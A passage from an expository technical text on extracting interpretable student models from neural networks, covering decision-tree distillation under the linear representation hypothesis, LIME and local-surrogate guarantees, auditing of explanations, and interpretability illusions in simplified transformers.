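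Each node of the tree has a clause, the list of conditions that an applicant must meet to reach it. This tree has seven clauses. The top node's clause is empty, so every applicant meets it. Below it are "salary" and "no salary", and each of the four leaves has a clause with two conditions, such as "salary and no missed payments". The function $\mathrm{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 if applicant $x$ meets every condition in the clause $S$, and 0 otherwise.

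Boix-Adserà applies the linear representation hypothesis to these clauses. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of the network's $m$ activations for applicant $x$. For every clause $S$ in the tree, there must be a list of weights $w_S$ such that

$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \ \text{ for every input } x, \qquad \|w_S\| \le \tau$$

where $\|w_S\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and $\tau$ is a fixed limit. No single neuron has to correspond to a clause. For example, "salary and no missed payments" could equal 0.8 times one activation minus 0.3 times another. But the network needs at least as many neurons as the tree has leaves, because no leaf's clause is a weighted sum of the other leaves' clauses.

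### From clauses to a tree

The tree is unknown, so the algorithm searches for the clauses with linear probes. A linear probe fits a weighted sum of the activations to one candidate clause. The clause passes if weights within the limit $\tau$ give a small enough mean squared error.

Suppose the activations represent only the seven clauses above, and applicants are uniformly random. The empty clause passes, and the algorithm extends it with each possible condition, which gives six candidates. "Salary" and "no salary" pass. "No missed payments" fails, because a weighted sum of the seven clauses has the same value for everyone at a leaf, and both leaves for unsalaried applicants contain people with and without missed payments. The best value at those leaves is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 for the unsalaried half of applicants, or 1/8 overall. The other three candidates fail for the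 same reason.

The algorithm then extends only the two clauses that passed. This gives eight of the twelve possible clauses with two conditions. With 100 features instead of three, it would give 396 of 19,800. The search stops here because the tree has depth two.

In the second phase, the algorithm gives each remaining clause a value $v_S$, the share of all applicants who meet it and get approved minus the share who meet it and get refused. A leaf labelled "approve" adds $v_S$ to a tree's score, and one labelled "refuse" subtracts it. The total is the tree's fidelity minus its fidelity error.

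Dynamic programming finds the tree with the highest score by solving the lower parts first and reusing the results. For salaried applicants, splitting on missed payments gives two leaves with values of $1/4$ and $-1/4$, which together contribute $1/2$ to the score, while splitting on the guarantor contributes nothing. For unsalaried applicants, splitting on the guarantor contributes $1/2$ and splitting on missed payments contributes nothing. The best tree therefore splits on salary first and has a score of 1, so its output always matches the network's. A greedy algorithm that splits on impurity would miss this tree because salaried and unsalaried applicants have the same approval rate. It would split on another feature first and need six leaves instead of four.

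### Why few clauses pass

Without the limit on the weights' size, a network with enough neurons could represent every clause, and the probes would reject nothing.

To see why, code each feature as $1$ or $-1$ and consider a clause with $k$ conditions, whose parity is the product of its $k$ features. Under uniform inputs, the average of the clause times this parity is $\pm 2^{-k}$, because the clause is 1 on a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs and the parity is constant on those inputs. Let $c$ be the vector whose entries are the averages of each activation times the parity. If the clause equals $w \cdot \varphi(x)$, then $w \cdot c = \pm 2^{-k}$, so $c$ must have norm at least $2^{-k}/\tau$.

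Parities of different sets of features are uncorrelated, so the squared lengths of all these lists add up to at most $B^2$, where $B$ is the greatest possible length of $\varphi(x)$. Each set of $k$ features with a represented clause uses up at least $4^{-k}/\tau^2$ of this total. There are $2^k$ clauses for each set, so the activations can exactly represent at most

$$8^k\,\tau^2 B^2$$

clauses with $k$ conditions. The number of features does not appear in this bound. If $\tau B = 10$, at most 51,200 clauses with three conditions can pass, while 1,000 features have 1.3 billion such clauses.

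Boix-Adserà's own proof also covers approximate representation, with a bound 16 times as large, but his lemma allows too large a mean squared error, $2^{-k-2}$. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the activations are just the features themselves and a constant 1. The sum $(1 + x_1 + x_2)/4$ approximates "$x_1$ and $x_2$" with a mean squared error of exactly 1/16, which is the limit for $k = 2$. All 1,998,000 clauses with two conditions therefore qualify, but the lemma's bound is 192,192. The proof works if the allowed error is $2^{-2k-4}$. With this stricter limit, the algorithm's probes need more resources, but the type of guarantee doesn't change.

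### How much faster than queries?

The theorem covers networks that exactly compute a tree with $s$ leaves and depth $r$ and satisfy the hypothesis for that tree. The table compares the computing times for a fixed error and $d$ features. The times in the last column are also polynomial in $m$, $\tau$ and $B$.

| Inputs | Queries alone | Activations, under the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| uniform | $\mathrm{poly}(d) \cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$ | polynomial in $d$ and $s$ |
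| any distribution | $d^{O(r)}$ | polynomial in $d$, $s$ and $2^r$ |

For uniform inputs, the improvement matters only for large trees. With 32 leaves, $s^{\log_2\log_2 s}$ is 3,125, which is less than $s^3$.

The improvement is much larger for arbitrary populations, where finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even with queries. Exhaustive search finds the best tree of depth $r$ in time $d^{O(r)}$, but for depth 5 and 1,000 features it must consider about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ clauses with five conditions. With $\tau B = 10$, the bound above leaves at most about 410,000 clauses with four conditions, and extending each by one condition gives at most about 820 million clauses with five.

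The factor $2^r$ causes problems for lopsided trees. A tree that checks 30 conditions in a row and stops at the first one that holds has only 31 leaves, but its depth is 30, and $8^{30}$ is about $10^{27}$. Under uniform inputs, the algorithm can cut off the deepest levels because few inputs reach them, but in another population most applicants may reach them. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether an algorithm could avoid the exponential dependence on depth.

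The probes use uniformly random inputs, even when the bank's applicants are far from uniformly distributed. This is easy because the engineers can run the network on made-up applications, but it requires the hypothesis to hold for applications that never occur in practice. Only the second phase uses real applicants.

### The experiment with random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 yes-or-no features. For each depth, he generated five trees and trained a 5-layer ResNet, a common type of neural network, to compute each one. Each network learned from 100,000 random examples, or a million at depth 5. At each level, the algorithm kept the $k$ clauses with the lowest probe error instead of applying a fixed error limit. The table shows some of the results.

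| Depth | $k$ | Share of inputs with the right answer, five trees | Average number of probes | Share of possible probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
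| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

At depth 5 with $k = 1{,}000$, four of the five extracted trees were right on 100% of inputs after rounding, and the fifth on 97%. A full depth-5 tree has 32 leaves, so one wrong leaf would account for an error of about 3%.

The results show that a search guided by probe errors can find the right clauses while skipping nearly all the others. They don't show that the activations represent the clauses exactly, since the algorithm used the errors only to rank candidates. The number of probes also isn't a direct measure of time, because each probe trains a linear model on 1,000 examples, which takes longer than checking how often a clause and an approval occur together.

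These are favourable conditions for the hypothesis, because each network learned from many noise-free examples with uniformly distributed inputs and labels from a small tree. A network trained on repayment records would have none of these advantages.

### Ordering model classes by interpretability

Boix-Adserà also uses distillation to compare the interpretability of model classes. If an efficient algorithm can turn every model in class $\mathcal{F}$ into an almost equivalent model in class $\mathcal{G}$, he considers $\mathcal{F}$ at least as interpretable as $\mathcal{G}$, because anyone with a model from $\mathcal{F}$ could convert it and read the result.

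Conversions can be chained. If the first has error at most $\epsilon_1$ and the second at most $\epsilon_2$, the combined error is at most $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$. For example, queries can turn a network that computes a junta on $k$ features into an explicit junta, which can then be converted into a tree of depth $k$. Computer scientists call such conversions reductions and chain them in the same way to compare how hard problems are.

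Agnostic distillation does not chain like this. Suppose the network refuses everyone, and the intermediate class contains only the model that approves everyone. The first step succeeds because that model is the best in its class. If the final class contains both "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", the second step picks "approve everyone" because it matches the intermediate model, even though it always disagrees with the network. Chaining still works if only the last step is agnostic.

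This order is a weak guide to what people can read. It places networks that satisfy the hypothesis for a small tree at least as high as trees, although nobody can read such a network before converting it. An efficient conversion can also produce a large model. A junta's size includes its full table of $2^k$ answers, so converting a junta on 20 features into a tree with a million leaves counts as efficient. So far the order covers only juntas, trees and the networks that compute them. Boix-Adserà suggests adding linear classifiers, nearest-neighbour models and logical circuits, and acknowledges that the order may not be able to compare two classes even when users find one easier to understand.

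### Graph networks as students

Some simple procedures can't be written as a small decision tree. Le and Weber give the example of deciding whether a path of at most two steps connects two points in a graph, such as a direct or one-stop flight between two of $n$ airports.

A tree that is always right needs a huge number of leaves, even if we count only maps where every flight touches one of the two airports. Such a map has no connection between them if the direct flight is missing and each of the other $n - 2$ airports lacks at least one of its two flights. This is true of a fraction $\tfrac12(3/4)^{n-2}$ of these maps. Every path to a "no" leaf must include at least $n - 1$ missing flights, so each "no" leaf covers at most a fraction $2^{-(n-1)}$ of the maps. Dividing the first fraction by the second shows that the tree needs at least $(3/2)^{n-2}$ leaves, or about 280 million for 50 airports.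 A tree that may make mistakes can be far smaller on some populations. If all these maps of 50 airports are equally likely, a single leaf that always outputs "yes" is wrong on fewer than one in a million.

A graph neural network can do the task in two rounds. The first round marks each of the other 48 airports that has flights to both ends, which takes two questions per airport. The second round checks for a direct flight or a marked airport, which takes at most 49 questions. In general, Le and Weber's student stores one bit at each point of the graph and updates these bits with a small tree for a fixed number of rounds $l$.

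Their extraction theorem assumes a different form of the linear representation hypothesis. For each clause in the update tree, the activations must linearly represent the result of running all $l$ rounds with that clause as the update rule. The algorithm again probes clauses and then assembles trees, but it must choose the trees for all $n$ points together. Its running time is polynomial in $s^n$ and $2^{nrl}$, where $s$ and $r$ are the size and depth of the update tree. For ten points, two rounds and trees of depth 3, $2^{nrl}$ is already about $10^{18}$.

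Le and Weber therefore call the algorithm efficient only when the number of points and rounds is fixed and the trees are shallow. This restriction is severe, because small graphs have few possible inputs. A graph with six points has 15 possible connections, so with one starting bit per point there are about two million inputs, few enough to list in a table. The theorem is more useful if each input also has many other features, which their framework allows.

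Their experiments provide little support for the new hypothesis. With six points and update trees of depth 3, probes had an average squared error of 0.33 on test data. The target is either 0 or 1, so always predicting 1/2 would have given 0.25. At depth 2 the error was 0.21. The extracted students were right on about 75% of inputs at depth 2 and 90% at depth 3, although the teachers were right on all of them. Probing every possible clause did not improve accuracy at depth 2, so the shortfall there didn't come from skipping candidates. The implementation simplified the final assembly, which may explain part of the shortfall.

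### Do trained networks satisfy the hypothesis?

Theory supports the hypothesis in some simple settings. Boix-Adserà cites proofs that a network trained on one junta can represent any other junta on the same features, with weights whose size depends only on the number of those features. Before training, some of these juntas would have needed far larger weights. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses how linear representations develop during training, but only for two concepts.

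The evidence from language models is mixed. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) extracts a direction for a concept at each layer and uses them to control and monitor models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found linear representations of concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness and geographical location. But it also reports that two models represented relations linearly when they occurred often in the training data, such as country and capital, but not when they were rarer, such as company and chief executive.

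How well a probe works can depend on which concepts it looks for. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, according to Lee and colleagues. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Boix-Adserà's algorithm tests only combinations of the input features, so it could miss a tree that the network has stored using other concepts.

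High probe accuracy is also a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a straight line can separate Monday from the other six, so a linear probe can identify Monday without error. But the theorem requires a linear function that outputs exactly 1 for Monday and 0 for the other days, and the best linear fit to those values explains only a third of their variance. Boix-Adserà considers an approximate version of this requirement more natural and says that his guarantees could extend to it.

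Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly from reading them linearly. A network stores features linearly if its activations are a sum of one direction for each active feature. If at most $k$ of $N$ features are active at once, about $k\log(N/k)$ neurons are enough to store them so that a non-linear method can recover them. Reading them with linear probes takes nearly $k^2\log(N/k)$ neurons. Boix-Adserà's theorem requires that the features can be read linearly. Trees are a favourable case because few features are active at once. An input satisfies only the clauses on its own path, which is at most 6 of 63 for a tree of depth 5.

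The requirement that the same weights work for every input is especially doubtful for language models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a direction that marks a statement as factual at the start of a conversation can mark it as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. General information unrelated to the conversation mostly kept its representation.

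A successful probe can also mislead if it computes the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compared linear and non-linear maps between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm. The non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear ones followed the network's own accuracy more closely. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests they had partly learned the task. The limit $\tau$ in Boix-Adserà's theorem restricts how much a probe can compute itself.

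The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. If it fails for the bank's model, a probe may wrongly reject a clause, and the algorithm may then miss the part of the tree below it. The bank could easily detect this by measuring the finished tree's fidelity on fresh applications, which requires no assumptions about the activations.

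The requirement that the network already computes a small tree may be harder to meet. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, used CART to fit trees to trained neural controllers with 50 input features. It reports about 1,800 questions per tree at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, while a tree of depth 5 has at most 31. CART builds trees greedily, which can make them larger than necessary, so smaller ones may exist, but at depth 15 the factor $8^k$ in the bound on clauses is about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$. Boix-Adserà considers decision trees almost certainly insufficient for large language models because these models memorise too much information for a small tree to hold. He suggests student models that combine a large memory with a small circuit or a short program.

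## What can be guaranteed for a simple model fitted around one input?

An applicant refused by a bank cares about one decision, and a simple model may describe the bank's neural network well near that applicant even if it fails elsewhere. Shrinking the region around the applicant lowers a linear model's approximation error, but the explanation then covers fewer people.

Take the earlier teacher $x^2$, where $x$ is an applicant's age, spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. Over the whole range, the best straight line explains none of the variance. Near an applicant with $x = 0.5$, however, the tangent line $x - 0.25$ misses the teacher's score by only $(x - 0.5)^2$. Within a radius of 0.5, which covers half of all applicants, the error is at most 0.25. Halving the radius cuts the largest error to 0.0625 and the coverage to a quarter. In general, if the teacher's second derivative never exceeds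 $M$ in size, the tangent's error within radius $r$ is at most

$$\frac{M r^2}{2}$$

With many features, shrinking the radius reduces the coverage much faster than the error bound. If the bank has thirty independent, evenly spread features, halving the radius in each divides the coverage by $2^{30}$, or about a billion, and the error bound only by four.

A small error also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Around $x = 0$ the tangent is flat, so it explains none of the variation in the scores, however small the region is.

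### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), in 2016. For tabular data such as loan applications, it has six steps:

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins that hold equal shares of the training data, by default four.
2. Make up new applicants by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from within it.
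3. Query the teacher on each made-up applicant.
4. Give each made-up applicant $x_i$ a weight that falls with its distance from the real applicant $\xi$, such as $\exp(-\|x_i - \xi\|^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is called the bandwidth.
5. Replace each feature by 1 if its value is in the same bin as the real applicant's, and by 0 otherwise.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression to the teacher's outputs and report its coefficients as the explanation.

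Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, work out what these coefficients converge to when the teacher is itself linear, with slope $a_j$ for feature $j$. They assume normally distributed features and leave out the penalty on large coefficients that the software normally adds. Their formula simplifies to

$$\beta_j = a_j \times (\text{mean of feature } j \text{ inside the applicant's bin} - \text{mean outside it})$$

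where both means use the weights from step 4. With $n$ made-up applicants, the fitted coefficients differ from these values by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A feature that the teacher does not use has slope zero, so its coefficient also tends to zero. The sizes of the other coefficients can be misleading, though. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, the two features matter equally to the teacher $10x_1 - 10x_2$, but LIME gives them coefficients of 11.4 and $-4.1$.

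### How an important feature can vanish

A coefficient is zero whenever the weighted means inside and outside the bin are equal, even if the slope is large. The weights centre the made-up values somewhere between the applicant's own value $\xi_j$ and the population mean $\mu_j$. A small bandwidth puts this centre near the applicant, and a large one puts it near the population mean. If the centre coincides with the midpoint $c_j$ of the bin, the two means are equal. This happens at

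$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi_j - c_j}{c_j - \mu_j}$$

where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation, provided that the right-hand side is positive.

Suppose income has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the linear teacher gives it a slope of 10, and the applicant's income is 0.5. With four bins, the applicant's bin runs from 0 to 0.674. The income coefficient is 1.3 at a bandwidth of 1, zero at 0.69 and $-1.9$ at 0.4. An explanation can therefore show income as helpful, irrelevant or harmful for the same applicant and teacher. For about 24% of applicants, some bandwidth makes the income coefficient zero. At that bandwidth, more samples only bring the estimate closer to zero. In the example with two features, Garreau and von Luxburg made the second feature's coefficient zero by changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53.

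By default, LIME's software measures distance differently, using only the zeros and ones from step 5. Garreau and von Luxburg's sequel, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers these default weights and again finds coefficients proportional to the slopes. If the teacher is linear and there is no penalty, the bandwidth cancels out, because all values outside the applicant's bin get the same weight. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) also finds that bandwidth has no effect for linear image models. However, binning can still make a feature vanish. If the bank uses five bins and incomes are symmetrically distributed, an applicant in the middle fifth gets a coefficient of zero for income, whatever its slope.

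### A local model that matches the teacher at the applicant

Garreau and von Luxburg also show that LIME's linear model generally gives the wrong output for the applicant it is meant to explain, even with unlimited samples. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) rules this out by requiring $w \cdot x = f(x)$, where $x$ lists the applicant's features, each coded as $1$ or $-1$, and $w$ lists the weights, at most $k$ of which may be non-zero. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant's interest rate of 8% is the sum of $-3$ points for a low debt ratio and $+11$ points for a short credit history.

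Their guarantee concerns what they call relevance error. It measures how much the teacher's output varies among people whom the explanation treats as equivalent to the applicant, meaning those with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$. They draw made-up people $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\sigma h}$, where $h$ is the number of features on which $z$ differs from $x$ and $\sigma$ now controls how local the explanation is. They prove that

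$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

Here the relevance error is the average of $\frac{1}{4}(f(z) - f(x))^2$, and the fidelity error is the average of $\frac{1}{4}(f(z) - w \cdot z)^2$.

For people with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$, the explanation's output is exactly $f(x)$, so $f(z)$ differs from that output by the same amount as it differs from $f(x)$. Their contribution to the fidelity error is at most the total. Their probability is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, the chance that $z$ matches $x$ on all $k$ features in the explanation, and dividing by this probability gives the factor in the bound.

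For five features, the factor is 32 when $\sigma = 0$, which makes all inputs equally likely. It falls to 1.27 when $\sigma = 3$, where a made-up person differs from the applicant on 1.4 of thirty features on average. The number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal explanation is polynomial in $k$, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log d$ for $d$ features, though the search is NP-hard. In experiments, an exact solver finished within seconds on small and medium problems, and the explanations had lower relevance error than LIME's. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, since it doesn't have to match the teacher's output for the applicant.

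The theorem doesn't guarantee that either error is small. If every five-feature explanation fits badly, the bound is large too. The guarantee applies to the made-up people, who may look nothing like the bank's real applicants.

### Fitting local models to real data

LIME can generate as many neighbours as it needs, so only computing time limits how far it can reduce the estimation error. Methods such as MAPLE instead fit all their local models to one sample of real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input being explained. This avoids generated inputs that could not occur in reality, but the local models can overfit.

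Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, bound this overfitting. Let $g_s$ be the local model fitted around a point $s$, and let $N_x$ be a distribution over points near $x$. With high probability over a sample $S$ of $m$ inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ from the population $D$,

$$\underset{x \sim D,\; s \sim N_x}{\mathbb{E}}\big[(f(x) - g_s(x))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \underset{s \sim N_{x_i}}{\mathbb{E}}\big[(f(x_i) - g_s(x_i))^2\big] + O(\rho_S\, \mathcal{R}_S \ln m)$$

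In words, the average error of nearby explanations on a new applicant is at most their average error on the sample, plus a penalty. $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the local models, which measures how well they can fit random labels and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if the neighbourhoods are all identical and $\sqrt{m}$ if they are all separate. If they are all separate, the penalty doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

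Li and colleagues work out a simple case where each neighbourhood covers a share $q$ of the population, which gives $\rho_S = 1/\sqrt{q}$. The penalty is then of order $1/\sqrt{qm}$, ignoring logarithms, where $qm$ is the number of sampled applicants in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 applicants and neighbourhoods that each cover 1% of them, each local model learns from only about 100 people.

For a smooth teacher and $d$ evenly spread features, as the radius $r$ shrinks, the squared error of a linear model falls like $r^4$, while this penalty grows like $1/\sqrt{m r^d}$. At the best radius, their sum falls like $m^{-4/(8+d)}$. Halving this sum takes about five times as much data with one feature and more than 700 times as much with thirty.

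Li and colleagues tested neural networks on several standard regression data sets. At some neighbourhood widths, $\rho_S$ grew only like $m^{0.2}$ and the error of the local models did not rise sharply. Widening the neighbourhoods always increased the error on the sample, but over some ranges of width it reduced the error on new data. They warn that neighbourhoods in high-dimensional data such as images may barely overlap, which would make the bound useless. The theorem also assumes that the bank trained its network on separate data. It limits only the average error, so one applicant's explanation could still be very poor.

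### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Methods that explain the same decision often disagree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a linear model to the teacher but use different neighbourhoods or measures of error. They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem about such explanations. Let $\ell(f, g, x)$ be the error of the student $g$ at the input $x$, and define the distance between the teacher and the student class $\mathcal{G}$ as the worst error of the best student:

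$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f, g, x)$$

Any explanation of the decision at $x_0$, however good in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood of $x_0$.

In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The explanation's largest error on that line is therefore its largest error anywhere, which is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ because no student in the class has a smaller worst error than that.

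The best straight-line approximation to the teacher $x^2$ is the constant 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The tangent at 0.5 has an error of at most 0.01 within a radius of 0.1, but its error at $x = -1$ is 2.25, so the interval from $-1$ to $0.5$ is a bad neighbourhood for the tangent.

The theorem rules out a linear explanation that stays accurate in every neighbourhood of a strongly curved teacher. An explanation may still work in every neighbourhood the bank cares about, because the neighbourhood used in the proof depends on the explanation and may extend far from the applicant. The theorem also concerns the largest error, which may occur at an input that almost never arises. If the teacher belongs to the student class, the distance between them is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

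In experiments by Han and colleagues on life-expectancy and home-loan data, LIME and similar methods were best at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero. Methods based on gradients, the slopes of the teacher at the input, were best when the test added small random changes. A bank's choice of test therefore partly determines which explanation method does best.

### Can an outsider check the explanations?

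A bank may have reason to give harmless-looking explanations for unfair decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants could detect this by pooling their decisions and explanations. Each explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the bank's network there. An auditor sees the decisions and explanations for $n$ random applicants and tries to estimate how many of the explanations are bad, meaning that the rule disagrees with the network on more than a chosen share of the region's population.

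The difficulty of the audit depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. If regions are tiny, the auditor rarely sees two applicants in the same one. Suppose the auditor can check each explanation on only one other applicant and finds disagreement in 10% of cases. Every explanation might be wrong for 10% of its region, or half might be perfect and the other half wrong for 20%. The data would look the same in both cases, but if "bad" means wrong for more than 15% of the region, no explanations are bad in the first case and half are bad in the second.

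Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses a more elaborate version in which even several people per region reveal nothing. For almost any population with a continuous feature, and for any auditing method, there is a network and a set of explanations on which the auditor fails at least a third of the time if

$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1 - 8\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$, the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, must be below $1/48$, and $\lambda$ must be small compared with the tolerances. They also give an auditing method that needs a number of applicants roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so locality largely determines the cost.

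Locality can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the population lies on three concentric spheres, and the network approves people on the inner and outer spheres but refuses those on the middle one. In a ball around any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With $d = 30$ features, this share is about $10^{-14}$. At this locality and a tolerance of 0.01, the lower bound is about two billion applicants.

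The bound is a worst case, and some banks' explanations may be much easier to audit. It also assumes that the auditor can't query the network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that an auditor with more access could overcome the problem, but they don't prove it. A simple calculation supports them. If an auditor can draw realistic applicants from one explanation's region and query the network on them, then by Hoeffding's inequality 738 queries are enough to measure the disagreement to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. But the auditor may have no real applicants from that region, and realistic ones are hard to make up.

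Cryptography can stop a bank from using one network for its decisions and another for its explanations. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank commits to one secret network and proves to each applicant that it ran LIME correctly on that network, without revealing the weights. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The proof doesn't show that LIME's explanation is faithful, and it can't stop a bank from training a biased network to produce innocent-looking explanations.

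### What a single explanation reveals about the teacher

The error bound for the tangent line requires a limit on the teacher's curvature, which the applicant usually doesn't know. For example, the function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ always stays within 0.001 of the line $x$, but its slope at zero is 11, so the tangent there is a good approximation only very close to zero.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this into a general test. They start with all the functions the teacher could be, given its output for the applicant, and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining functions have a lower Rademacher complexity. If the teacher could be any differentiable function with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, its slope at one point is not informative,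 because the slope there can change while the function's values stay the same outside a tiny region. If the teacher is linear, its output and slopes at one point determine the whole function.

They prove similar results for several other kinds of explanation, but the general claim in their title remains a conjecture. They also call explanations without such assumptions "meaningless", which goes further than their proofs. A slope does describe a differentiable teacher in some small region, but the applicant can't tell how small that region is.

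The provider can supply the missing information by limiting how complicated the network is or by stating a region where the explanation holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers describe such regions to applicants in plain language. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refuses an applicant without savings, and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger amount also works, that opening a checking account would invalidate the advice, and that changing jobs might too. The model is a decision tree, so the provider can read these conditions from its splits. A neural network has no such splits, so its provider would have to establish the region another way.

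## What does a student keep or lose beyond the inputs it was fitted on?

A fidelity guarantee bounds the average error over one population, so a student can meet it and still disagree with the original model on everyone in a small group. If the overall fidelity error is $\epsilon$ and a group makes up a share $p$ of applicants, the error within the group can be as high as $\epsilon/p$. A tree with an error of 1% could disagree with the bank's network on 20% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and on every member of a group that makes up 1%.

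Small students are especially likely to get small groups wrong. Suppose the bank can add one more question to its tree. One candidate would correct every decision for a group that makes up 1% of applicants, all of whom the tree currently gets wrong. Another would correct one decision in twenty among the richer half of applicants. The first lowers the overall error by 1 percentage point and the second by 2.5, so the best-fitting tree uses the second and still gets the small group's decisions wrong.

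The bank's usual test may not reveal the problem. The bank uses 18,450 random applications to measure the overall error to within 0.01. Only about 185 of them come from a group that makes up 1% of applications, enough to measure that group's error to within 0.1. To measure it to within 0.01, the bank needs 18,450 applications from the group itself. It can search its archive for them and run both models on them.

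### When the population changes

Suppose the population changes from $D$ to $D'$, and no input becomes more than $B$ times as likely as before. The inputs on which the two models disagree had a total probability of $\epsilon$, so their new probability is at most $B\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{error}_{f,D'}(g) \le B \cdot \mathrm{error}_{f,D}(g)$$

The tree described at the beginning disagrees with the network on 3% of salaried applicants and 15% of the self-employed. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 30% and nothing changes within either group, then $B = 3$. The error rate rises from 4.2% to 6.6%, well below the bound of 12.6%. The error rate would have reached the bound if all the original disagreements had been among the self-employed.

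If applications arrive that had probability zero before, no finite $B$ exists and the old error does not bound the new one. Two trees that agree on every old application can disagree on all of these new ones, and no amount of old data can show which tree is closer to the network on them.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured such losses in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then tested them on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening ones. The networks were almost always right on new strings, even when the pattern of opening and closing was unfamiliar,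 but they were right only about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

The second layer's attention compares vectors that represent the brackets to determine which earlier brackets affect a prediction. The researchers then simplified this step by keeping only the few dimensions of these vectors that captured the most variation in 1,000 training strings, a common way to make a network's internal workings easier to study.

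Networks simplified to four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns, but they often differed on unfamiliar ones, which the originals predicted almost perfectly. A network simplified to eight dimensions still failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. This is probably because the dimensions it kept captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which are enough for easier strings.

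Another simplification had the opposite effect. It gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket, a rule that doesn't depend on any data. This version matched the original networks on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, so someone who studied it would expect the originals to generalise better than they do.

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. Simplifying one attention component at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The largest losses came when a network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Of the predictions of this kind that the original network got right, simplifying one component to 16 dimensions preserved 75% in Java and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

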